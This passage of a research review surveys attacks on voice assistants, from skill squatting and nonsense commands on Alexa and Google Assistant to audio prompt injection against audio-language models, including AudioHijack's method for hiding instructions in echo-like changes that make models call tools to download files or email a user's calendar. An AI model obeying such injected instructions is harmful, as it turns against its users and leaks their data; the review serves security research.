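The toolkit made no attempt to find the worst change for a given model, so the results describe ordinary trouble rather than attacks. Liu and colleagues tested five models on two collections of conversations about travel and bookings, Frames and MultiWOZ. They measured the F1 score,

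F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers that it finds. The answers here are intents together with their slots. These are the scores of three models on MultiWOZ:

| Model | Original | Word changes | Paraphrases | Misheard words | Hesitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 93.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
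| MILU, a recurrent network | 91.3 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 78.0 | 83.7 |
| CopyNet, which writes its answer as text | 91.0 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

On Frames, a much smaller collection, BERT started at 78.8 and fell to between 70.3 and 75.9.

On MultiWOZ, paraphrasing replaced 74% of the words and lowered BERT's score by about 5 points, while speech recognition errors changed only 15% of the words and lowered it by 11. The difference probably comes from the slot values, because recognition errors altered 41% of them and paraphrasing only 13%. These scores understate the harm to users, because the toolkit usually changed the correct answers to match DeepSpeech 2's errors and dropped slots it could no longer find. If DeepSpeech 2 transcribed a destination as "lester", a model could be marked correct for booking a train to a place that doesn't exist.

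Self-corrections lowered BERT's score on the hesitation test more than any other type of hesitation. Removing them raised the score by 5.1 points, while removing pauses raised it by 2.1 and removing repetitions or false starts made almost no difference. A self-correction puts a wrong but plausible value into the sentence, and the model has to recognize that "sorry" cancels it.

Liu and colleagues also tested real speech. They took 120 combinations of intents and slots from MultiWOZ, had people express each in two different ways, and transcribed the 240 recordings with DeepSpeech 2. BERT scored 65.2, which was 28 points lower than on the original test and well below its score on any of the artificial ones. A single spoken request can combine odd phrasing, a hesitation and a misheard name. The researchers checked BERT's errors by hand and found that 44% involved unfamiliar wording and 29% involved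 features of speech, with some overlap. Wording was therefore a bigger problem with real people than the artificial tests had suggested.

### Does higher accuracy mean more robustness?

BERT had the highest original score in the table and also coped best with most of the changes, which might suggest that a better classifier is also a sturdier one. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, found otherwise. They reused LAUG's paraphrases and hesitations to test models that track slots across a whole conversation. A model got credit only if it filled every slot correctly, both before and after the change:

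consistent accuracy = (1/n) · (number of cases right in both versions).

Two models that copy slot values out of the conversation were right in about 62% of the original cases, compared with 53% to 55% for three models that write the slots as new text. The copying models were right on both the original and the paraphrased version in 36% of cases, while the writing models were right on both in 43% to 45%. About four in five of the writing models' correct answers therefore stayed correct after paraphrasing, compared with fewer than three in five of the copying models'.

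The copying models did better with unfamiliar names, at 16% against 8% to 11%, because they can copy a name they have never seen. But Cho and colleagues made these names by scrambling letters, as in "mbadgceir" for "Cambridge", and speech recognition would hardly ever produce such spellings.

This partly contradicts the toolkit's original study, in which the models that write their answers as text were less robust. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't establish which design is safer. They show that a ranking of models on clean text may not hold on altered text.

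### Language models as intent classifiers

Developers can now skip the special training and give a language model the list of intents and the request. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tried this with 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their robustness test used 500 requests from MASSIVE, Amazon's collection of voice-assistant requests, which has 60 intents and averages 6.8 words per request. They altered each request in four ways and looked mainly at the 28 models that got more than 30% of the unaltered requests right.

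| Change | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Typing errors | 1.3 to 25.9 |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 2.2 on average, at most 6.4 |
| Removing punctuation | almost none |
| Lower case | 0.0 for every model |

Again, accuracy on clean text didn't predict robustness. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typing errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3 points, so the two scored about the same on requests with errors. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers generated only one random set of errors, and 1.3 points is only six or seven requests. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence of robustness, because an identical result for 28 models suggests that the requests were already in lower case and the test changed nothing.

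For voice requests the results are fairly reassuring, since typing errors can't be spoken and swapped words did little harm. However, Ganesh and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, hesitations or misheard words, which caused most of the trouble in 2020.

All of these losses are also small compared with the errors the models made on unaltered requests. Even the best model misclassified 28% of those requests. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common mistake was confusing "play music" with "music query", a request for information about music. The prompt named the intents without explaining them, and these two names overlap much as "cancel" and "pause" do. The large models behind commercial assistants may well do better, and their developers can write a proper description of each action.

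### Disguised requests

Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, tested deliberate disguises rather than random typing errors, although on mathematics problems and not on voice commands. Their classifiers sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text so that a system can send each prompt to a suitable model. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks without changing the facts or the answer. The mildest version adds a few words such as "function" and "return". The next begins with the first line of a Python function and continues in prose. The strongest presents the problem as a bug report.

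The table shows how often each classifier still recognised mathematics. The "trained classifier" is a small network trained on the internal activations of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. NormStat only compares the typical size of those activations with reference values for each category, and needs no such training.

| Classifier | No disguise | Coding words | Function header | Bug report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
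| GPT-5, asked directly | – | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano, asked directly | – | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| NormStat on Qwen3-32B | 98% | 92% | 81% | 0% |
| Trained classifier on Qwen3-32B | 87% | 12% | 0.4% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 42% | 11% | 6% | 0% |

Adding a few coding words was enough to make the trained classifier mislabel problems. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to separate the categories by their vocabulary, so the added words made it classify the problems as coding. The added words mostly did not mislead GPT-5, which had serious difficulty only with the bug reports.

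NormStat may have done well because it tends to misclassify mixtures of code and prose as mathematics. It would then correctly label mathematics disguised as code without being any better at identifying intent. On Qwen3-32B, it recognised only 25% of the programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test that mixes code with prose descriptions. Disguising code as mathematics would be a fairer test.

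The bug reports raise the same problem as "pause the alarm". Chen and colleagues describe them as still recognisable as mathematics, and used GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano to check that the three versions were in the intended order of difficulty. But a person could reasonably classify a bug report about a misbehaving function as code, in which case part of the drop to 64% wouldn't be an error. The researchers call the set a controlled stress test, not a sample of what people write.

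People are unlikely to dictate a function header to a smart speaker. A spoken counterpart would be "add 'cancel the alarm' to my to-do list", which contains the words of one intent but expresses another. A classifier that relies on vocabulary might delete the alarm. Since people do say such things, this would be easy to test on MASSIVE's intents with human labels, and the results would reveal more about assistants than tests with disguised mathematics.

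## Can misheard or misread speech trigger the wrong command or the wrong app?

Some attacks exploit the predictable mistakes assistants make with ordinary speech sounds, without computed noise or a search for synonyms. Nonsense syllables that rhyme with a command have occasionally set off Google Assistant. Diverting people to the wrong app has worked much better. An attacker publishes an app under a name that the assistant tends to transcribe when people ask for a different app. In 2018 tests on Alexa, this worked at least once for 25 of 27 names. Google has since closed its store for voice apps, and Amazon's newer assistant can choose a service without the user naming it.

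### Nonsense that rhymes with a command

Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2019), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, started from five three-word commands, such as "turn on light". They replaced the consonants at the start of each word, threw out any result that was a real English word, and had a speech synthesiser read the rest aloud. They did the same with the wake phrase "Hey Google".

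The researchers sent these clips to Google Assistant as files until they had three working versions of each of five commands. Getting these 15 successes took about 2,000 tests, a success rate of less than 1%. They found no working version of a sixth command, "who am I". They also collected 15 nonsense versions of the wake phrase.

For the over-the-air test, the researchers combined every wake phrase with every command and played the 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Only four worked, one for "turn on light" and three for "turn light red". All four began with the same nonsense wake phrase, which therefore worked with 4 of the 15 commands, while the other 14 failed with every command. This suggests that the wake phrase was the main obstacle. The successes were also unreliable, since a clip that had worked once didn't always work again, whereas the files gave the same result every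 time.

Seventeen native English speakers listened to 12 of the successful clips. Three recognised "turn on light" in one clip, but nobody identified any other command or the wake phrase. Eight heard no meaning in any clip, and one heard "hands off the yacht". The commands were well hidden in this small online test, though a person at home could also get a clue from the device's response, such as a lamp turning red a second later.

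### Why the recogniser doesn't reject nonsense

Bispham and colleagues also said the meaningless phrase "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times. It wrote "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". A person would have noticed that these weren't words, but the recogniser looked for the real words that fitted best. In a traditional system, that means choosing the word sequence W with the highest value of

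P(sound | W) · P(W).

The first factor is the acoustic model's score for how well a word sequence fits the sound, and the second is the language model's score for how common the words are. Some sequence always has the highest product, even if every sequence fits badly.

Suppose a nonsense clip has only two candidate transcripts (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Fit to the sound | Language model | Product |
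| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "turn on light" | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| "burn a kite" | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

"Burn a kite" fits the sound twice as well as the command "turn on light", but people say the command far more often, so its product of fit and frequency is 5,000 times larger. If the recogniser turns the products into shares of their total, the command gets 99.98%. The shares only compare the candidates with each other, so the command can get a high share even when it fits the sound poorly. A clearly spoken "turn on light" might fit its own recording half a million times better, with a value of 10⁻³.

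A recogniser could reject any clip whose best match is very poor. But accents, distance and a running tap also make the match worse, so a strict limit would reject speech from legitimate users too. Google Assistant had some way to reject input, because it responded to some of the nonsense clips by indicating that it hadn't understood. It ran web searches for others.

In a log of one successful clip, the transcript changes as the sound arrives, passing through "some months cause pain" and "what's my car's paint" before ending as "what's my name". Bispham and colleagues argue that the language model helps the attacker here. It seems to do the same once Whisper has transcribed a few words wrongly. The transcript doesn't have to match the intended command exactly. One clip aimed at "turn on light" was transcribed as "switch on the light", and language understanding treated it as the same request.

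### Sentences that mean something else

The second half of the study dealt with real words that were interpreted wrongly. The researchers built a dummy banking app for Alexa, modelled on Capital One's, with three intents: check the balance, list recent spending and pay a bill. They gave each intent eight sample phrases and switched on Amazon's fallback option, which lets an app reject a request that scores too low for all of its intents.

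They then wrote sentences that kept some of the words or the grammar of a sample phrase but meant something unrelated. The app accepted six of them. It treated both "How much ice-cream do I have" and "What is a currant" as questions about the bank balance. "Currant" sounds like the "current" in "current balance". "I have spent my life doing this" brought up the list of transactions. The app rejected other sentences, including "The bill was passed".

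Bispham and colleagues don't report how many sentences they tried, so the six successes don't give a success rate. One of the six is doubtful because it asks about "dough", which is slang for money. The app had only 24 sample phrases, while commercial developers usually supply many more. Alexa's built-in functions were trained on large numbers of real requests.

These errors have a similar cause to those with nonsense syllables. The classifier has three banking intents and none for ice cream, so it matches "How much … do I have" to the closest one, the balance question. The fallback option adds a fourth answer, "none of these", but the classifier still needs a limit on how far a sentence can differ from its 24 examples. If the limit is strict, the app rejects requests that customers phrase in their own way.

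An attacker would also have to get past the wake word and open the banking app first. The study tested neither step.

### How an outsider's phrases join the shared classifier

Bispham and colleagues attacked an app whose phrases they had written themselves. On the real platforms, thousands of outside developers wrote phrases, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Life after Speech Recognition*, describe what happened to them. (This is a different group from Zhang, Mi and colleagues, whose study comes up below.)

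A developer chose an installation name, which users said to add the app, and an invocation name, which they said to open it. The platform automatically combined these names with words such as "install" and "open". The developer could also define custom intents with sample phrases, such as "What is my balance?". The platform merged the phrases from all apps with those for alarms, music and its other built-in functions to build one intent classifier for all users.

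The paper draws this classifier as a tree in which each branch is a word. For an app called "The True Bank Skill", one path runs through "install", "the", "true", "bank" and "skill". If a rival developer registers "The Truth Bank Skill", the tree gains a branch for "truth" next to the one for "true".

| What the user says | Before the rival registers | After the rival registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
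| "Install The True Bank Skill" | the genuine app | the genuine app |
| "Install The Truth Bank Skill" | probably an error message | the rival's app |

The rival has added a possible answer to the classifier without changing the genuine app or anything the user says. As a result, a slip of the tongue that used to be harmless now leads to the rival's app. This makes the attack a borderline case of an adversarial example.

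The tree is a simplified reconstruction, since neither company publishes its system. Bispham and colleagues, drawing on Amazon's research papers, describe a two-part system for custom intents on Alexa. One part guarantees that a developer's sample phrases reach the right intent, and a statistical part handles phrases that no developer supplied. The two accounts are consistent, because a user who says the rival's exact phrase gets the rival, and the statistical part has no basis for inferring that the user meant something else.

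Both platforms could accept commands with small slips, such as "open True Banks". Google Assistant always did so, but Alexa did so only for apps that the user had already installed.

To test the example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues published four rivals to their own banking app and recorded 30 people asking for the genuine one. When they played the recordings to Alexa, three of the four rivals opened, though in their conference slides they say all four did. They don't report how many of the 30 people were diverted.

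### Skill squatting

In the True Bank example, the user has to make a mistake. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) looked for cases where the user says the right name but speech recognition transcribes a different one. The term "squatting" comes from the web, where people register misspelled addresses to catch visitors who mistype the real one.

Alexa didn't offer transcripts directly, so the researchers built an app that sent back whatever text Alexa passed to it. They used recordings of 188 single words by 60 speakers from six dialect regions of the United States, and sent each recording 50 times because Alexa didn't always transcribe the same recording the same way. Of about 572,000 transcripts, 68.9% were correct. Alexa did worst on short words. It never got "bean", "calm" or "coal" right, but always recognised "forecast" and "tiger".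 The words were spoken on their own, so the 68.9% figure is a poor guide to Alexa's accuracy on normal requests.

An attacker needs errors that are both frequent and predictable. "Unadvised" is useless for this purpose, since Alexa always got it wrong but in 147 different ways. Kumar and colleagues looked for words that Alexa got wrong more than half the time, with a single wrong answer making up more than half of the errors. They found 24:

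- Eight were words that sound the same, such as "sail" and "sale".
- Ten differed from the wrong answer by one speech sound, such as "luck" and "lock".
- Two were compounds that Alexa split, such as "outdoors" into "out doors".
- One was a misspelling, and three had no obvious explanation, including "mill", which became "no".

To test whether such errors could send users to the wrong app, the researchers identified the predictable errors again using recordings from only 30 of the speakers, which gave 27 words. For each word, they built two test apps, one named after the word and one named after its usual error. They then used the other 30 speakers' recordings to ask for the first app. The second app opened at least once for 25 of the 27 words.

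"At least once" is a low bar, but the individual rates are often high. The wrong app opened more than half the time for 18 of the words, and the average over all 27 is 59%. The range is very wide:

| App requested | Rival app | Share of requests that opened the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Full | Four | 26.8% |
| Main | Maine | 3.1% |
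| Boil | Boyle | 0% |

A transcript is only a rough guide to which app will open. In the last row, Alexa got "boil" wrong every time in the transcription test and nearly always wrote "boyle", yet the rival app never opened. Kumar and colleagues found no clear explanation. For other words, the attack worked better than the transcripts had suggested, perhaps because Alexa has fewer possibilities to choose from when it selects an app by name.

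Some errors affected one group of speakers more than others. A rival app named "Feed" received 59% of requests for "Fade" from speakers in the Mid-Atlantic, but 15% from speakers overall. Of 11 such attacks aimed at a region, 8 worked significantly better on the intended group, as did 10 of 12 aimed at men or women.

The researchers ran all of these tests in Amazon's developer environment with their own apps. In the public store, the original 24 words matched only 31 app names. To reach more names, the researchers broke the errors down into speech sounds. If Alexa turns "luck" into "lock", it may also turn "duck" into "dock". They used this method to predict errors for 12,869 new words, and Alexa made the predicted error at least once for about 28% of them. By the same method, 72.5% of the names in the store could be targets, but that figure is unreliable because the predictions were wrong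 for most words.

The store already contained 381 pairs of names that the method marked as easy to confuse. Eight pairs looked suspicious, though Kumar and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone had created them on purpose. One pair was "Phish Geek", about the rock band Phish, and "Fish Geek", about fish. A disappointed reviewer of "Phish Geek" got "Some fish have fangs!" instead of facts about the band.

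### The word "please"

The wrong app can also open when the user makes no mistake and the transcript is perfect. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) reports that Alexa and Google Assistant picked the app with the longest name that matched the request. If one app is called "sleep sounds" and another "sleep sounds please", a user who says "open sleep sounds please" gets the second.

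In a survey of 156 people with an Amazon or Google speaker, about 60% said they would add "please" when opening an app, and 28% said they had opened an app they didn't want. The researchers then chose ten apps on each platform and registered test apps that added extra words to their names. On Alexa, the version with "please" opened for all ten. On Google Assistant it opened for none, apparently because Google filtered out names containing that word. When the researchers misspelled it as "plese", all ten attacks worked because speech recognition treated the two spellings as the same sound.

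This study also has the best evidence from real users. Zhang, Mi and colleagues published harmless imitations of a popular app that plays sleep sounds, along with a control app whose name resembled no other. These are the results for one imitation and the control over three weeks:

| | "sleep sounds please" | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 325 | 200 |
| Requests the app didn't understand, per user | 1.11 | 0.56 |
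| Sessions that the user quit at once, per user | 0.61 | 0.06 |

People left the imitation immediately about ten times as often as the control, probably because they realized from the welcome message that they were in the wrong app. More than a fifth of the requests that the imitations couldn't interpret were for sounds that only the popular app offered. We can't tell from the figures how many of the 325 users had wanted the other app, but some clearly had.

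At least one developer may have had the same idea. The store had a popular app called "dog fact" and another called "me a dog fact". The second name makes little sense unless it is meant to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact".

### LipFuzzer

Kumar and colleagues started with recognition errors, and Zhang, Mi and colleagues started with polite phrases. Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked how often the intent classifier caused the errors and how many apps had names that people were likely to get wrong.

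#### Which step fails?

The researchers asked 40 people to remember and repeat commands for 30 popular Alexa apps, then played the 312 usable recordings to an Echo. Alexa did what the command called for in 193 cases and something else in 119. Two workers typed out each failed recording and agreed on the words in 109 of them. The researchers then played these transcripts to the Echo in a clear synthetic voice. If Alexa now got the request right, the original failure must have come from the sound of the recording, and if it still failed, from the wording.

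Alexa still failed in 84 of the 109 cases (77%). The researchers attribute these failures to the intent classifier and the other 25 to speech recognition, which they say struggled mostly with accents.

But the synthetic voice repeated the speakers' own mistakes. One person had asked for "Airport Security Line Waiting Time" when the app was called "Airport Security Line Wait Times". Another had asked for "Nick Drew" instead of "Nick True". The classifier's failure to correct these errors is a weakness, because a person would often have understood, but it isn't the same as misreading a correct request. The participants were also repeating names from memory, some of them long, so they may have made more mistakes than regular users would.

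#### From language rules to likely slips

Changing letters at random would produce endless variants that nobody would ever say. LipFuzzer, the tool that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built, tries to produce only plausible ones. ("Fuzzing" is a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs.)

The researchers collected 498 rules about how people misspeak from linguistics papers and websites for learners of English. Of these, 53 concern sounds, 264 words and 181 grammar. A rule might describe how speakers swap the endings "-ed" and "-s", or how people in one region use a different word for something. They rewrote each rule in a logical form that a program can apply, such as "if one word ends in -ed and another in -s, the endings may change places". The tool's project page, SUCCESS Lab's *LipFuzzer*, gives other simple examples, such as dropping "the" or putting "my" in front of a name.

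The rules then became links in a network. Each node is a form that a piece of language can take, such as a word ending in "-ed", and each link leads to a form that a speaker might produce by mistake. The weight of a link is in essence

weight = (times speakers made this slip) / (times they could have made it).

The researchers estimated the weights from recordings of people repeating sentences, and updated them as they collected more slips. The paper calls this a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events, in this case common mistakes, by their probabilities.

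LipFuzzer takes a command from an app's page in the store and breaks it into sounds, words and grammatical parts. It looks up each part in the network, follows the links to likely slips, and drops any path whose probability is too low. A synthetic voice then speaks each altered command to a real device. The researchers call an altered command effective if the device fails to do what the original would have done.

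On 1,104 commands from popular Alexa apps, 37.7% of LipFuzzer's variants were effective at first. Updating the weights raised this to 42.5%, and dropping the unlikely slips raised it to 59.5%. With the unlikely slips dropped, LipFuzzer produced about ten variants per command. The researchers also asked 60 people with some technical background to think of possible slips, and these participants came up with about two.

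#### What "vulnerable" means

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then ran LipFuzzer on both stores:

| | Amazon Alexa | Google Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps examined | 32,892 | 2,328 |
| "Potentially vulnerable" | 26,790 (81%) | 2,295 (99%) |
| Apps sampled for a test on a device | 1,000 | 200 |
| "Verified vulnerable" in the sample | 715 (71.5%) | 59 (29.5%) |

An app counts as potentially vulnerable if LipFuzzer can produce at least one slip for its commands. LipFuzzer can do this for nearly any phrase, so the 99% rate for Google mostly reflects how easily the tool produces slips.

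Verification is more informative, but it doesn't involve an attack. The researchers played misspoken versions of the app's name to a device and checked whether the app opened. If Alexa answered "I can't find that skill", they counted the app as vulnerable. No rival app had opened, and in most cases there probably wasn't one. The result shows that a rival could register the altered name. An attacker would still have to publish an app under that name and wait for users to make that particular mistake.

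If the samples are representative, about 19,000 Alexa apps and 680 Google apps had such a gap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider the verified percentages a lower bound, because they didn't count cases where the device stayed silent. Silence was especially common with Google apps, so the difference between the platforms may be smaller than it looks. Google's greater tolerance for slips probably explains part of the difference.

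Short, distinctive names were less vulnerable. For the payment service PayPal, LipFuzzer found only two effective slips in the installation name. Once the app was installed, Alexa tolerated small slips such as "check my balances". Users could misspeak a longer name, "Skyrim Very Special Edition", in more ways.

The paper compares its 26,790 Alexa apps with 531 in the study by Zhang, Mi and colleagues and 25 in the one by Kumar and colleagues, and concludes that LipFuzzer finds far more. But the three numbers count different things. The 26,790 are apps for which a slip exists. The 531 are apps in the store whose names already sounded the same as another app's name, or as a common way of asking for that app, despite a different spelling. The 25 are test apps that Alexa confused. The apps in the last two groups are closer to a working attack than those in the first.

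### What a diverted user could lose

A user diverted to the wrong app talks to a program on the attacker's server, which can give false answers or ask for a password. Kumar and colleagues built a working demonstration of this phishing attack against the American Express app.

Most apps on the old platforms handled nothing so valuable. In *Read Between the Lines*, Shezan, Hu and colleagues (2020) examined 82,770 listings from both stores and found that 5.55% accepted sensitive commands, such as unlocking a door or reading out a bank balance. About 90% of these commands belonged to smart-home apps. The percentage is a better guide to the harm from hidden voice commands than from squatting, because hidden commands can only use what the genuine app offers, while a squatter decides what to ask for. Even a fake quiz could request an email address.

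*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), a study of 90,194 apps in the old Alexa store, showed that a developer could publish under any company's name, so a squatting app could also appear to come from a trusted company. Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) designed *SkillFence* to defend against confusion between apps. It secured about 91% of the apps a user would need, but had a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

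### How assistants choose apps now

The attack on Google's voice apps no longer has a target, because Google has closed the open store of voice apps in which the researchers found confusable names. In June 2022 Google announced that it would shut down conversational actions, its name for third-party voice apps, and encouraged developers to move to Android apps, as Voicebot reported in *Google Assistant Actions (Voice Apps) to Sunset, Focus Shifts to Android Apps* (2022). Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview* gives the end date as 13 June 2023. Google also planned to remove the directory in which users could find these apps. The assistant kept some outside services, since voice commands for Android apps, media and most smart-home devices remained.

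With Alexa+, Amazon has moved towards choosing outside services by matching requests to what each service can do. These services now connect through add-ons, which the assistant activates when a request matches, so users don't need to remember brand names or special opening words, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*. Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, announced three developer kits for connecting outside services. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026) reported the assistant's release to all American Prime subscribers in February 2026.

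An add-on can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to list the functions a language model may call. Amazon's *Choose the proper Alexa+ integration approach* also describes a route for services that fit one of Amazon's supported categories. Both kinds of add-on must pass certification before launch. Digital Trends' *Amazon just turned Alexa into a full blown app store* names Priceline, Lyft, Headspace and Virgin Atlantic among the first companies to test the MCP route.

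This should make some of the old attacks harder. If a user asks for a ride to the airport, speech recognition has no app name to get wrong, and adding "please" shouldn't change which service fits. A language model may also interpret "Capital Won" as Capital One when someone asks for a bank balance. But the squatting experiments described here predate Alexa+, so they don't show how often it makes that correction.

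The new method also lets the model choose the app when a user asks for a ride without naming a company. A dishonest developer who gets through certification then doesn't need a name that sounds like Lyft. It may be enough to describe the service in a way that makes the model more likely to choose it.

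## What changes when a large language model does the understanding?

An intent classifier that misreads a request can only pick another action from its list. A large language model can only call the tools its developer has connected, but it writes the details of each call itself, including web addresses, email recipients and whole messages. An attacker who controls the model's output therefore controls these details.

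An audio-language model also makes it harder to tell a request from the material it refers to. Someone might say "summarise this voice message" and then play the message. The model receives both as sound and has to infer from the content which one is the instruction.

In 2026 researchers altered recordings so that 12 of 13 open audio-language models followed the attacker's instructions in most attempts, whatever the user had asked for. The recordings also worked on three commercial services, though less reliably. Transcribing the sound first would probably stop this attack, but any instruction spoken aloud would still reach the model through the transcript.

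### The user and the stranger

Much of the research on audio-language models is about jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has blocked, such as advice on committing fraud. The user controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. *'From Prompt to Perturbation'* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken jailbreaks on six systems, some with a separate transcript and some without, and found both designs vulnerable.

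A third party is a bigger worry for an assistant's owner. This attacker controls only some of the audio the model hears, such as a voice note, the soundtrack of a video or their own microphone in an online meeting. They don't know what the user will ask about it, and the user may be listening. The resulting action may also not break any of the model's rules. People often send their calendars to others, so a model that refuses dangerous requests may still carry out an attacker's request to send one.

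### Talking over the user

The simplest third-party attack is to say the command while the user is talking. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing commands into recordings of users' requests and giving the combined audio to 11 models. Many of the commands began with a phrase announcing a new task, so that the model would treat what followed as an update from the user or the system. The models could call more than 50 simulated tools, and another language model helped judge whose instructions they had followed. In loudspeaker tests, Liu and colleagues also showed that foreign-language commands work from across a room.

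Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 69% of cases, averaged over ten ways of disguising the command. Two of the ten rely on frequencies people can't hear, and without them the average is 64%. The model obeyed 91% of the foreign-language commands but only 16% of the whispered ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, 27%. But it carried out only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have resisted mainly by failing to understand. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) similarly found that models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to mislead with injected speech, while those with stronger safety training tended to resist it better.

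### AudioHijack

People can hear a spoken command even if they don't understand it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes AudioHijack, an attack that hides the instruction in small changes to an ordinary recording. The attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one.

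#### Writing the first words of the reply

AudioHijack makes the model's reply begin with text the attacker has chosen, rather than making the recording sound like a command to the model.

Suppose a user uploads a recording and asks what language the speaker is using. A normal reply would be "The speaker is using Spanish." The attacker wants the reply to start by announcing a web search, or to consist of the tool call for that search. As with Whisper, each word depends on the ones already written, so a reply that starts by announcing a search is likely to continue with the tool call. If the model writes a complete tool call, the software around it runs the call as usual.

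Call the original recording x, the altered one x′ and the attacker's text t. The attack solves

minimise [average over requests c of loss(t, given x′ and c)] + α · [distance between x′ and an echoing copy of x] + β · max(κ − A, 0).

The first term makes the attacker's text likely. The attacker can't know what the user will ask, so they average over many possible requests, just as an over-the-air attack averages over many possible rooms.

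The last term concerns attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier piece of its input when it writes a word. The weight determines how much that piece contributes. A is the average share of attention that goes to the recording while the model writes the attacker's text, and the term adds a penalty if A is below the floor κ. Chen and colleagues added this term because they had noticed that in failed attacks, the model's attention went mostly to the user's request.

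Tests on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from the French company Mistral, separated the effect of optimising a recording over many requests from the effect of adding a term to increase the model's attention to the recording. Recordings optimised for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the attacker's aim. Optimising over many requests raised the success rate to at least 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-request version but only 1 to 14 points to the many-request version. Most of the attack's success on new requests therefore comes from the variety of requests used in optimisation. Attention to the recording also rose without the term, so the term seems to speed up an increase that happens anyway.

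#### Getting a gradient through the tokens

Some audio-language models turn sound into tokens before passing it to the language model. They match each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook, and keep only that entry's number. This step provides no useful gradient for optimizing an attack on the audio.

If a slice has the value 2.3 and the codebook contains 1, 2 and 4, the nearest entry is 2. If the attacker nudges the slice to 2.4, the nearest entry is still 2, so the rest of the model receives the same input and the attacker learns nothing about which direction helps.

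AudioHijack gets around this by calculating the slope as if the model had used a blend of all the entries, with more weight on the nearer ones. One way to set the weights is to make each proportional to e to the power of minus the distance:

| Codebook entry | Weight at 2.3 | Weight at 2.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 18.0% |

The weight of entry 4 has gone up, so the attacker can see that the nudge leads towards it, although the model would still pick entry 2. The real method works the same way, but it also adds random noise to the scores, and real slices are long lists of numbers. The attack uses the blend only to find a direction, then runs the model with its normal, hard choice to check the result.

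#### Hiding the change as an echo

AudioHijack convolves short stretches of the recording with small filters instead of adding a quiet noise. An echoing room alters sound in the same way. The filters start out as the echo of a real room, and the middle term of the formula keeps them close to it, so the result resembles the same recording made in a room with more echo.

The altered recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 to 30 decibels when compared with a naturally echoing copy of the original. The better of two standard methods that add noise gave 22 to 27 decibels. This comparison doesn't count the echo itself as a change, and Chen and colleagues ran no listening test, so their claim that the changes are imperceptible rests on automatic measures. A listener might well notice that a recording echoes more than it should, but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

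#### Results on open models

The researchers tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose ten texts that make the model say it can't hear the audio, refuse a request, state a falsehood, pass on a link or take on a new persona. For each combination of model and text, they altered one 15-second recording and tried it with 100 requests they hadn't used to train the attack, for a total of 13,000 trials. The attack worked in 84% to 94% of trials on average, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

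The exception was SpeechGPT, with a success rate between 15% and 42%. SpeechGPT represents all sound with 1,000 tokens, whereas the other two models that rely entirely on tokens have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think this leaves the attacker too few distinct inputs to choose from. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the size of one model's vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary would also discard detail that the model needs for legitimate requests.

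A reply that begins with the attacker's words doesn't always end the way the attacker wants. Two of the models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the falsehood and then corrected it.

Three of the 13 models can call tools. For these, the researchers counted a success only if the model called a tool, wrote the call correctly and filled in the attacker's details:

success rate = (share that called a tool) × (share of those with correct syntax) × (share of those that ran as intended).

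| Attacker's aim | Form of the planted text | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the web | tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar and email it | sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

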